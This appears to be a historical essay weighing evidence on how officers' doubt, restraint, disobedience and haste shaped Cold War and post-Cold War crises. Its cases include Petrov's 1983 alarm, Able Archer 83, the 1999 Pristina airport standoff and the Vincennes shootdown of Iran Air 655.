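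Russian archives may hold records that would settle much of this. The General Staff's duty log for that night would show whether anyone tried to reach Andropov. The written procedures then in force would show whether leaders could follow the preliminary command with a launch order before any explosion. Forden and colleagues describe the launch authority arrangements of the time as unclear.

A launch seems very unlikely on the available evidence, even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The radars would have contradicted him before the expected time of impact, and five missiles were too few to make waiting dangerous. The preliminary command is harder to rule out. Petrov most plausibly prevented a smaller but still dangerous step, an increase in nuclear readiness during a very tense month.

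### The alert order that almost everyone ignored

Petrov's case involved one officer and one alarm, so it cannot show how many of his colleagues would have done the same. The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s is better evidence, because about thirty command centres received it and only one, which belonged to a division, obeyed. The order went to the central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces and to the command posts of its missile armies and divisions.

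This evidence is rare because the same false order reached a whole group at once, including people whose responses made no difference. Roughly 97 percent of the centres did not obey it. Most near misses become known through one person who doubted, and nobody can say how many others would have complied in the same position.

If the thirty decisions were independent, one case of obedience would be statistically compatible with an obedience rate anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in six. They may well not have been independent, since a division could have telephoned its army headquarters, or heard from it, before deciding. The order also concerned readiness rather than a launch, and the account omits what revealed the error.

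Even when each unit is unlikely to obey an order, sending it to many units at once can make it likely that at least one will. If each of thirty centres independently had a one-in-thirty chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey is about 64 percent. A warning that has to pass through a chain of officers is safer in this respect, because one doubter can stop it.

### The Norwegian rocket and Yeltsin's briefcase

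On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula picked it up. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than earlier ones from the site, and on radar it resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified neighbouring countries of the launch in December, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

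Podvig doubts the familiar account of what followed, in which President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase, waited, and decided not to fire. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase, known as the Cheget, to talk to his military commanders. But no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the launch, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after. Chatham House also notes that it is unclear when Yeltsin became involved. The first news report, from the Interfax agency, cited a defence ministry source as saying that missile defences had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

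If Podvig is right, there may have been no presidential hesitation. No known account has the leadership issuing the preliminary command either, so the event is weak evidence about whether leaders' hesitation restrains escalation. It is better evidence that radar operators need advance notice of launches. The radar had detected a real rocket, so checking the equipment for faults or generally distrusting it would not have helped. The operators needed Norway's letter about the launch. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

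### Whether distrust was the brake

Soviet operators had good reason to distrust their equipment. Chatham House reports that twelve Oko satellites had failed by the time of Petrov's alarm. Podvig says the record of malfunctions helped reduce the danger, because operators tended to interpret an ambiguous signal as another fault.

Basic probability shows why the officers were right to doubt the alarms. If a system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is roughly *a* / (*a* + *f*), where *a* is the chance of an attack on a given night and *f* is the chance of a false alarm. The table uses invented figures, with an attack chance of one in a million per night in a calm period and one in 10,000 in a tense one.

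| How often the system gives a false alarm | Chance an alarm is real, calm period | Chance an alarm is real, tense period |
|---|---|---|
| One night in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| One night in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 2 |

An officer with the poor system could dismiss every alarm and almost always be right, even in a tense period, when an officer with the better system would face the 50-50 odds that Petrov described.

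Better equipment produces fewer false alarms, but whether it makes a mistaken response less likely depends on how the crews react. Suppose a poor system gives a false alarm one night in 100, and its crews believe one false alarm in 100. They will be fooled one night in 10,000. If a better system gives a false alarm only one night in 10,000, but its crews believe every alarm, they will be fooled just as often. The better system would still have an advantage in a real attack, which crews used to dismissing alarms might also dismiss.

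Besides distrusting the equipment, Petrov judged that five missiles made no sense as an attack and that a war was unlikely to start without warning. An officer with excellent satellites could use the same reasoning today, but it would be much less help during an actual crisis, or if the false picture showed hundreds of missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) says that computer systems make errors less likely but that cyberattacks have increased the potential for false alerts. An attacker faking an alert would have no reason to limit it to five missiles.

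The importance of an officer's doubt depends on what follows the alarm. Crews could be sceptical while Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, but under launch on warning commanders need crews to believe the system quickly. A 2024 revision of Russia's doctrine extended its clause on missile launches to massive launches of other air and space weapons, without explicitly requiring that the attack be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed less than the text, because Russia's geography still gives its leaders very little time to decide. But if Russian commanders no longer plan to wait for explosions, an officer who wrongly confirms an alarm cannot count on that wait to expose the mistake before anyone fires.

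## Able Archer 83 and the decision not to match a Soviet alert

On 5 November 1983, less than six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, Leonard Perroots learned that Soviet crews in East Germany were on alert and had orders to arm their aircraft. Perroots ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. NATO was about to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Perroots advised his commander, General Billy Minter, not to respond by raising the alert level of real American forces, and the Soviet alert ended within a week. Some writers credit Perroots with stopping a dangerous escalation, but he didn't learn about the most worrying part of the Soviet alert until December, and he later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known.

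### What was new in the exercise

Able Archer, the last part of a series of exercises called Autumn Forge, was an annual command-post exercise in which headquarters from Turkey to England practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, describes the script for 1983. In it, wars in the Middle East drew in both superpowers, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO then struck East European cities with nuclear weapons, and struck again when the Soviet advance continued.

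Much of what is known about the changes to the exercise in 1983 comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review kept secret until 2015. NATO tested new release procedures, with more messages going from headquarters to subordinate units. In earlier years the imaginary forces had been at General Alert from the start. In 1983, messages sent beforehand moved them up from normal readiness one stage at a time, so anyone listening would have heard something closer to a real mobilisation. NATO had also changed its message formats substantially, according to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

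Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that Autumn Forge included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights. Staff also mistakenly referred to B-52 bomber flights as "strikes". It is unclear how much of this Soviet observers noticed.

Sources disagree about the dates of the exercise. The advisory board gives 7 to 11 November, the British report gives 2 to 11 November, and Perroots remembered a start on 3 November. A letter published in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects the British dates, citing a US Air Force report written after the exercise. The Soviet alert began on the evening of 2 November, which by the board's dates was five days before the exercise. In that case, Soviet commanders were responding to an exercise they expected, and its new features can explain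 the alert only if Soviet intelligence had learned of them in advance.

### What Soviet air forces did

In his *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) wrote that the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were ordered to arm the aircraft of one squadron in each regiment and have them ready within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that its crews were loading a wartime combination of weapons they had never carried before.

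The news from Poland was more alarming. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the whole Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert. Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, had ordered the alert, which included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The advisory board also lists helicopter flights that carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.

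| Soviet activity | When it happened | When American officials learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter-bombers in East Germany on alert | From the evening of 2 November | 4 November; Perroots read the report on the 5th |
| Suspension of ordinary military flights | 4 to 10 November | About a week after it began |
| Nuclear preparations by the 4th Air Army | At about the same time | 2 December |
| KGB telegram asking its officers abroad for signs of an attack | 8 or 9 November | In detail in 1985, after the officer Oleg Gordievsky defected |

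The flight ban was hard to spot because it ran into a weekend and then the 7 November holiday for the Russian Revolution, when few aircraft would have flown anyway.

The preparations in Poland may have had a less threatening explanation. In October a new Soviet directive had set time limits for loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft, 25 minutes for one weapon and 40 for two. The 4th Air Army apparently rehearsed the procedure that month during an inspection. Some of its November activity may have been further practice, although the board thought the overall pattern showed real concern about an attack.

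### The advice to General Minter

Perroots told Minter about unusual activity in East Germany and said it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should increase "real force generation", meaning the actual preparation of aircraft and crews for combat. Perroots replied that they should watch the situation carefully, because there was too little evidence to justify a higher alert.

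In Slate's more dramatic 2021 retelling, Minter was about to respond in the usual way, and Perroots held him back because he saw that matching the Soviet alert might trigger a war. In Perroots's own account, Minter only asked a question. Perroots said he waited because the evidence was weak, and did not mention a fear of provoking the Soviets.

The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* makes clear that Minter could have ordered the alert on his own authority. Perroots did not list the steps it would have involved. If Minter had copied the Soviet order, crews would have loaded real weapons onto part of the force and kept those aircraft ready to take off at short notice. Ramstein, the headquarters base in West Germany, was already simulating such preparations in a local exercise.

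The exercise also had NATO simulating State Orange, one of its alert stages. Perroots later learned from Gordievsky's reports that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from that stage. One of the best signs that this was only an exercise was that nobody was preparing aircraft for combat, and a real American alert would have removed that sign. Soviet commanders might then have raised their own readiness further, and Perroots's staff would have reported that to Minter as new evidence of a threat.

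Waiting was also risky, because a Soviet surprise attack would have caught more American aircraft unprepared on the ground.

### What Perroots learned afterwards

Perroots wrote that the reports from East Germany and Poland together made "a much more ominous picture". He spent six months urging colleagues to take the episode seriously and suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday. In January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency, he set out his concerns in the addendum. He wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given had he known in November 1983 what he found out later.

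Perroots had not known how far Soviet preparations had gone, or that some people in Moscow might fear a NATO attack. The first piece of information would have strengthened the case for an American alert, and the second would have strengthened the case for restraint. If the report on the 4th Air Army had reached him on 5 November without any evidence of Soviet fear, he would have been better informed but might have made a more dangerous recommendation.

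In the CIA's reply to the addendum, two officials also wrote that, even with better intelligence, another officer in the same position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences" unless Washington supplied timely assessments. They attributed this concern to Perroots and called his concerns legitimate where they dealt with Washington's support for commanders. They also noted the paradox that Perroots believed he had been right for the wrong reasons.

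### The 1990 review

Perroots had also sent his addendum to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the president on how well the intelligence agencies work. The board spent about a year on its 94-page review, reading hundreds of documents, examining six years of intelligence assessments and conducting more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Jones and colleagues call it the only study written with access to all the American intelligence files on the episode. The board did not interview Soviet officials, though it recommended that the government do so. Its review is therefore better evidence of what American intelligence knew than of what Soviet leaders believed.

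The board called Perroots's recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It wrote that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking about a surprise attack might have changed. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

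The board most harshly criticized two 1984 intelligence estimates, which stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. It wanted analysts to weigh both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20 percent chance that the Soviets were afraid and an 80 percent chance that their warnings were propaganda. Suppose wrongly dismissing real fear would do ten units of harm, and wrongly dismissing the propaganda explanation would do one. The expected harm would be 2 (0.2 × 10) from dismissing the fear and 0.8 (0.8 × 1) from dismissing the propaganda explanation. A government should then take care not to frighten the other side, even if it thinks the fear is probably fake.

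### The case against a war scare

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. He names Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny among the other scholars who have challenged the view that the exercise nearly led to war. He notes that sceptics tend to be the scholars who use sources from the Soviet side.

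Warsaw Pact records from the time support him. As Miles (2021) reports in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, East Germany's defence minister briefed the country's leader on the exercise without alarm. The East German military knew the script beforehand and concluded that the nuclear part was included for the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. However, these records show only what Moscow's allies thought, and the Soviet air commanders who ordered the alert may not have told them why.

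Years later other Soviet officers, like Danilevich and Batenin, remembered little fear of an attack. Admiral Vladen Smirnoff called Able Archer "just a typical exercise", and General Igor Kondratev of military intelligence told an interviewer that he didn't understand the special interest in it. Batenin said that Soviet monitors listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. If so, they had a way to tell the exercise from an attack, but it would have helped less if Soviet commanders planned to strike before NATO gave the order.

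Miles thinks the Soviet leadership manufactured much of the war talk to turn people against new American missiles in Western Europe. "We scared our own people," the Kremlin foreign policy aide Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov said later. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

Miles also plays down RYaN, the KGB project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that a research institute was still working on it and that the central decisions "have yet to be taken". This is good evidence that a computer warning did not drive the alert. But KGB officers in NATO countries were already collecting information for the project. According to the advisory board, Moscow had demanded reports from them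 every two weeks since February 1983, even when they had nothing new.

The 1984 estimates also argued that a government expecting a nuclear attack would surely have alerted more than a few air units. The board replied that commanders might have been preparing quietly to avoid provoking the attack they feared. It also noted that analysts had assumed, without evidence, that units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness.

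### Where the two sides differ

The sceptics have better evidence about what Soviet leaders believed, while Perroots's side has better evidence about what the air units did. The board admitted that it could not measure the leaders' fear. Miles fairly argues in his 2021 article that jamming pods on aircraft do not prove that crews had loaded nuclear weapons, but he does not discuss the December report of nuclear preparations in Poland. He also writes that Gordievsky's reports, rather than new information about Soviet actions, changed Perroots's mind. The addendum contradicts this. Perroots cited the December report as completing his understanding of the episode, and he was already campaigning about it in the following six months, well before he saw Gordievsky's material in 1985.

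Both sides' accounts may make Gordievsky, who was spying for Britain from the KGB's London office, seem a more direct witness than he was. He saw the telegram asking for signs of an attack but did not know about the military alert. According to Perroots, Gordievsky never believed in the threat and suspected that the alarm might be an internal political ploy. His evidence shows that Moscow was urgently looking for signs of an attack, but not that it thought one was likely, since intelligence services also look for attacks they consider unlikely.

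Both accounts could be largely right, since the leaders in Moscow may have been calm while the head of the air force ordered precautions. The danger then would have been that commanders on each side would react to the other's preparations, though calm leaders might still have stopped them. The *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* concluded that the reason for the Soviet response remained unclear.

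The episode is poor evidence that people recognise danger and hold back, whether Miles or the board is right. If Miles is right, there was little danger to recognise, and if the board is right, Perroots did not know how serious the danger was, so his restraint cannot count as a judgement of it. Petrov, by contrast, knew that he might be dismissing a real attack. Perroots still deserves credit for guessing that the Soviets were reacting to the exercise and for declining to act on weak evidence. But such caution restrains an officer only while the evidence is weak. In November 1983 it was weak partly because the most alarming report arrived four weeks late, so slow intelligence may have done as much as Perroots's caution to hold back a response.

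### The deleted pages

The State Department published the addendum in February 2021 in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive then sued for a copy of the original. In October 2022 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the document could stay secret even though the government had already published its text. An editorial on the History News Network said the decision would undermine public trust. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024.

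The volume disappeared from the State Department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, which summarised Washington Post reporting. When the Post broke the story in November 2025, the National Security Archive published copies of the missing pages. A department official said both courts had upheld withholding the information and the department did not have to announce the change. The Archive replied that the appeals court had said nothing about removing pages already in print.

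According to The Daily Beast, the missing section included a warning that the exercise had brought the United States "closer to nuclear war than most realized". Perroots was more cautious, writing that it was uncertain how close war had come "or even if that was a possibility at all". The deleted pages also contained evidence for the sceptics. In one document Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, recalled that the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid.

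Historians can still read the copies, but much of what they know about the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations comes from a paragraph that Perroots wrote five years later. The original intelligence report might show whether crews in Poland went beyond the loading drills they had practised in October.

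## Pristina airport in 1999 and other refusals in the field

Perroots gave advice that a general had asked for, whereas the British general Mike Jackson refused a direct order in June 1999. Wesley Clark, the American who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had told him to block a runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo against Russian aircraft. The evidence is much better than for B-59, because both men wrote memoirs and broadly agree on what they said to each other, though they disagree about whether the order was dangerous.

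### Three days in June

NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo. Yugoslavia then agreed to withdraw and let in a NATO-led peace force, KFOR, which Jackson commanded from near Skopje in Macedonia. Russia wanted its own sector, but NATO feared this would split the province. Fox (1999), in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, reports that KFOR entered 24 hours late because several contingents, especially the American one, were not ready. The delay gave the Russians time to enter Kosovo first.

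At 8.50 a.m. on Friday 11 June, about 250 Russian peacekeepers drove out of Bosnia into Yugoslavia with "KFOR" freshly painted on their vehicles. In Frontline's *General Wesley Clark*, Clark recalls telephoning NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, who told him to reach the airfield first. Clark ordered Jackson to prepare to land four airborne companies there by helicopter.

Jackson worried that he might not be able to reach those soldiers by land. Serb forces had prepared the bridges and tunnels on the road into Kosovo for demolition, and he thought a relief column could take days or weeks, according to passages from his memoir quoted in *Pristina*, a popular retelling (Gareth, 2026). France withdrew its troops from the plan, while British paratroopers waited beside their helicopters. Jackson had decided to resign rather than give the order, but he did not have to. Clark says political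 leaders chose not to contest the Russian move, partly because Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told Washington the move was a mistake.

By the time NATO troops crossed the border early on Saturday, the Russians held the airport. That evening Jackson flew in and shared a flask of whisky with their commander, Viktor Zavarzin, in the wrecked terminal. Clark, meanwhile, was trying to get American helicopters to block the runway so that Russian transport planes could not land. In Gareth's account, the American contingent first declined and then changed its mind, but by then the weather was too bad to fly. Clark also asked Admiral James Ellis, the American between him and Jackson in the chain of command, but Ellis balked, according to the Newsweek article that revealed the dispute, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999).

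Clark flew to Skopje and confronted Jackson at about 8.30 on Sunday morning. As he tells it in PBS's *Retired General Wesley Clark's "Waging Modern War"*, they telephoned Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces. Guthrie sided with Jackson and said his American counterpart, Hugh Shelton, did too. Clark then called Shelton, who said he supported Clark but that neither he nor Guthrie wanted a confrontation.

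Clark told Jackson to accept the order or leave the chain of command. Jackson accepted it but suggested using British armoured vehicles, which would block a runway better than American helicopters. Clark agreed, and London promptly forbade using the vehicles.

Jackson may have expected London to refuse. Clark told the American radio programme Fresh Air, in *General Wesley Clark discusses his new memoir, "Waging Modern War"* (2001), that Jackson had a subordinate call London. In Gareth's version, Richard Dannatt, who commanded the British armoured brigade, telephoned the Ministry of Defence himself, and Jackson denied knowing that he would. The biographical article *Richard Dannatt* states that Dannatt already had orders to veto the use of British troops. Whatever Jackson intended, switching from American helicopters to British vehicles gave the decision to the government most likely to refuse.

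Nobody blocked the runway, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russian military aircraft cross their airspace. After several days of talks, Russia and the United States agreed that Russian troops would serve in the German, French and American sectors rather than in one of their own.

### The famous line and Captain Blunt

Sources give different dates for Jackson's best-known remark, that he would not start the Third World War for Clark. Fox places it in a conference call on Friday 11 June. *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions*, an early Irish Times report on the Newsweek story, dates it to 24 June. Both generals' memoirs place it in a private argument. Jarvis, who interviewed Jackson about his book, locates the argument in Jackson's office, and Clark dates the meeting to Sunday 13 June. Since the two generals had opposite reasons for telling the story, their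 agreement is good evidence for that date. Jackson may also have said something similar earlier.

Retellings usually leave out Clark's reply. According to his memoir, quoted in Elkins's *When thieves fall out*, Clark answered that he was not asking for a world war. He wanted the runways obstructed so that NATO would not later have to deal with "an issue that could produce a crisis".

The story of James Blunt, a 25-year-old cavalry captain who later became a famous singer, has changed more. In the BBC's *Singer James Blunt 'prevented World War III'*, Blunt says Clark directly commanded him to "overpower" about 200 Russians at the airfield, and that the word "destroy" came over the radio. He says he and his colleagues were questioning the instruction when Jackson told them by radio to encircle the airfield instead. Blunt says he would have refused to attack even without Jackson's order, but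 in his account he never had to. In We Are The Mighty's version, Blunt refuses an order to advance and block the runway before Jackson intervenes.

It is also uncertain whether Clark ordered an attack. In his interviews he describes a plan to arrive before the Russians and an order to obstruct the runways, neither of which required destroying a Russian unit. In Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls 'World War Three' Moment in Kosovo*, Adrian Freer, the brigadier who negotiated with Zavarzin at the airfield, recalls that it quickly became clear there could be no talk of evicting the Russians. Someone may have made the order harsher as it passed down to Blunt's troop, or Blunt, who first described the episode publicly eleven years later, may have remembered it as harsher than it was.

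### Was Clark's order reasonable?

Clark had reason to fear Russian reinforcement. Bisenic's *25 years of NATO bombing of Serbia (41)*, a compilation of memoirs from both sides, quotes US secretary of state Madeleine Albright on a call after the seizure in which Ivanov warned her that if NATO deployed in the area before agreeing on Russia's role, more Russian troops would come and occupy northern Kosovo. Clark reasoned that vehicles on an empty runway would stop the reinforcements without a shot. He thought the Russians were too weak to choose a direct confrontation, though he admitted there was a risk.

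Clark also believed he had Washington's support, and says Washington had suggested blocking the runways. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told The Irish Times that he doubted Clark would have taken the risk without American support. Eyal thought it suited others to blame Clark alone.

Clark's order to block the runway had lost much of its purpose by Sunday morning. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had closed their airspace to Russian military aircraft, and NATO troops surrounded a small Russian force that was running short of food and water. Jackson, who had met Zavarzin the night before, was sure the Russians would fight if pressed. Driving armoured vehicles onto a runway they were guarding would have risked a fight to stop aircraft that probably could not come. Clark's plan had made more sense on Friday, before the Russians arrived, although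 it would then have meant entering Kosovo earlier than NATO had agreed with the Serbs.

### How close it came to fighting

The Russians could not have held the airport against the thousands of NATO troops on their way. It is less clear how many more Russians might have come. Albright remembered six transport planes prepared for a thousand soldiers. Her deputy, Strobe Talbott, recalled a report one night that planes carrying 10,000 had taken off despite being refused overflight. At Albright's ratio, 10,000 soldiers would have needed about sixty aircraft, so the report was probably wrong, but even a false report could have led NATO commanders to act.

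The more serious danger was that a skirmish would restart the war over Kosovo. General Leonid Ivashov, who helped organise the Russian move, described a fallback plan to fly to Belgrade if NATO attacked and quickly arrange joint resistance with the Yugoslav army, which was still armed and still withdrawing. Freer thought a shooting war "could have escalated very easily". Bill Clinton wrote that, fortunately, the two sides had not been on the brink of a world war. Both can be right, since renewed fighting in Kosovo that killed Russians would have been a grave crisis even if it came nowhere near nuclear use.

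Disobedience on the Russian side may have helped cause the confrontation. Ivashov says that the chief of the General Staff, Anatoly Kvashnin, ordered the column to turn back after it had entered Kosovo. He says he told Zavarzin to keep going, since President Yeltsin had approved the operation, and suggested that Zavarzin switch off his mobile phone. Vladimir Putin, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, later remembered Kvashnin proposing the seizure, so it is hard to say who disobeyed whom.

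### The red card

NATO governments keep final authority over the troops they lend to the alliance. Fox explains this doctrine by distinguishing operational control from operational command. A NATO general with operational control can give a national contingent orders only for the mission its government has endorsed. If an order goes further, the contingent's commander can consult his capital and decline, which soldiers call playing a red card. Fox counts at least three such refusals during the move into Kosovo.

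Clark accepted this, telling Fresh Air that the refusal "wasn't technically disobedient or insubordinate" and that the United States insists on the same right. Some American politicians were more critical. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that commanders could not have second-guessing at every level. Shelton told the committee that he found Jackson's conduct "troubling", although he had discussed the problem with Guthrie at the time and had not wanted a confrontation either.

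Jackson was therefore in a far stronger position than an officer who disobeys alone. He could telephone London, whereas Savitsky on B-59 could not reach Moscow. He argued with Clark over three days, while Petrov had only minutes to decide. In refusing Clark, Jackson was also siding with his own government, which was also his superior. His refusal was consistent with what he told Jarvis, that soldiers must obey the elected government or leave the army. Jackson and Dannatt both later became head of the British Army.

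Jackson first refused Clark's order before he knew that Guthrie would support him, and he took a real professional risk in doing so. Resigning might have been the honourable course, but Clark could then have given the order to someone else. Jackson was more useful as a brake while he stayed in his post and kept arguing.

The veto depends on a coalition whose members disagree. No foreign government has the right to stop an American general who commands only American troops, or a crew in a national nuclear force. The veto can also block helpful actions. Clark complained that Washington would not let American units leave their sector to help other contingents except in an emergency, while other countries were sending troops to help the Americans.

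### The Okinawa claim

John Bordne, a former American airman, said that a launch crew on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control, refused an order in the early hours of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. If his account is true, this would be a much purer case of lone disobedience. Aaron Tovish published Bordne's account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015.

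According to Bordne, several crews received coded radio orders to launch nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at Bordne's site, was suspicious because the forces had not gone to the highest alert level, as they should have before a launch, and because most of his targets were outside the Soviet Union. When a lieutenant at another launch site prepared to fire anyway, Bassett sent armed men to stop him. Bassett then demanded that headquarters either raise the alert level or cancel the launch, and headquarters cancelled it.

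Tovish cited a Japanese journalist who said that a second veteran, speaking anonymously, had confirmed the story. Other veterans of the missile unit told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that it was false. Bassett had died by the time the story appeared, and no published document from 1962 confirms the order. Secrecy could explain the missing documents, but it explains the shortage of witnesses less well, because many people should remember such an alarming order if it was sent to several crews. The claim is possible but unproven, so it is weak evidence that crews refuse mistaken orders.

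### When officers refuse, stall or comply in name only

Open refusal is only one way to resist an order. In a 2021 article on the diversity of military disobedience, the political scientist Eric Hundman distinguishes defiance, refinement of the order, grudging obedience, and exit. Jackson went through most of these in three days. He prepared to resign on Friday, refused the order on Sunday, and then accepted a modified version, which his government blocked. Counting only open refusals would miss the modified order, which ended the matter.

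Peter Feaver's 2003 book *Armed Servants* treats civilian leaders as employers who cannot watch everything their officers do. In Feaver's account, officers are more likely to stall when they disagree strongly with an order, when nobody is monitoring them closely, and when they do not expect punishment. In simplified form, an officer complies if the probability of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment exceeds what he would gain by resisting. Clark's flight to Skopje was an attempt to monitor Jackson more closely, and Guthrie's backing lowered the punishment Jackson could expect.

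By this reasoning, resistance should also be most common when it is easy to disguise. When Clark wanted helicopters on the runway on Saturday night, Jackson's chief of staff told him that the weather ruled it out. That was apparently true, but it was also convenient, and a distant commander could not easily have known whether it was an excuse. Successful stalling often leaves no record, so historians probably undercount it. A launch crew has far less room for excuses because it has a code to check and a set time to turn its keys.

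Professional training gives officers limited help with orders like Clark's. According to US National Defense University course material for senior officers, the system has clear guidance on illegal orders, but the material leaves open what an officer should do about "unwise" ones. Clark told Jackson that the order was legal, and Jackson objected mainly because he thought it was foolish. An American officer with the same objection and no second government to call would have had to persuade his superiors, stall, resign or disobey.

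## Cases where human fear and haste drove escalation

Petrov, Perroots and Jackson are known because they held back. Their cases cannot show whether officers calm crises more often than they inflame them, because a few famous acts of restraint could come from a handful of dangerous moments or from hundreds. A fair comparison must also include people who faced a doubtful report or an unwelcome aircraft and attacked. The best documented of these people served on an American cruiser whose computers recorded the information available to the crew.

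### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system that tracks many targets at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's tapes with the crew's testimony almost second by second.

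The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to be nervous. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate Stark by mistake the year before, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. There were intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. When flight 655 took off from there, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

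The first error was a false identification. Aircraft answer certain radio queries automatically, and one type of answer comes only from military aircraft. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. He announced that the plane was an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the plane was late. Another officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

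| | Ship's recorded data just before firing | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only the type that civilian aircraft also use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Course | Steady, inside the 20-mile-wide airway | Moving into an attack position |

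The airliner passed through 7,800 feet only while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Crew members seem to have thought that reading came earlier.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap. They attributed it to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The operator who relayed track information was sure he was watching an F-14. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak, so he took every chance to broadcast warnings himself, and by the end he was shouting. Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, the captain's air warfare adviser, passed on the reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing.

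Simpler mistakes could also have contributed. Investigators thought the operator might have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and been understood to mean altitude, since the large screens could not show altitude. The airliner had also briefly carried the track number 4474 before the system settled on 4131. Minutes later, calling up 4474 returned data on a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported. The inquiry found that no other aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the old number and read accurate data about the wrong plane.

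The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. Crist gave Lustig a letter of censure, which the secretary of defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

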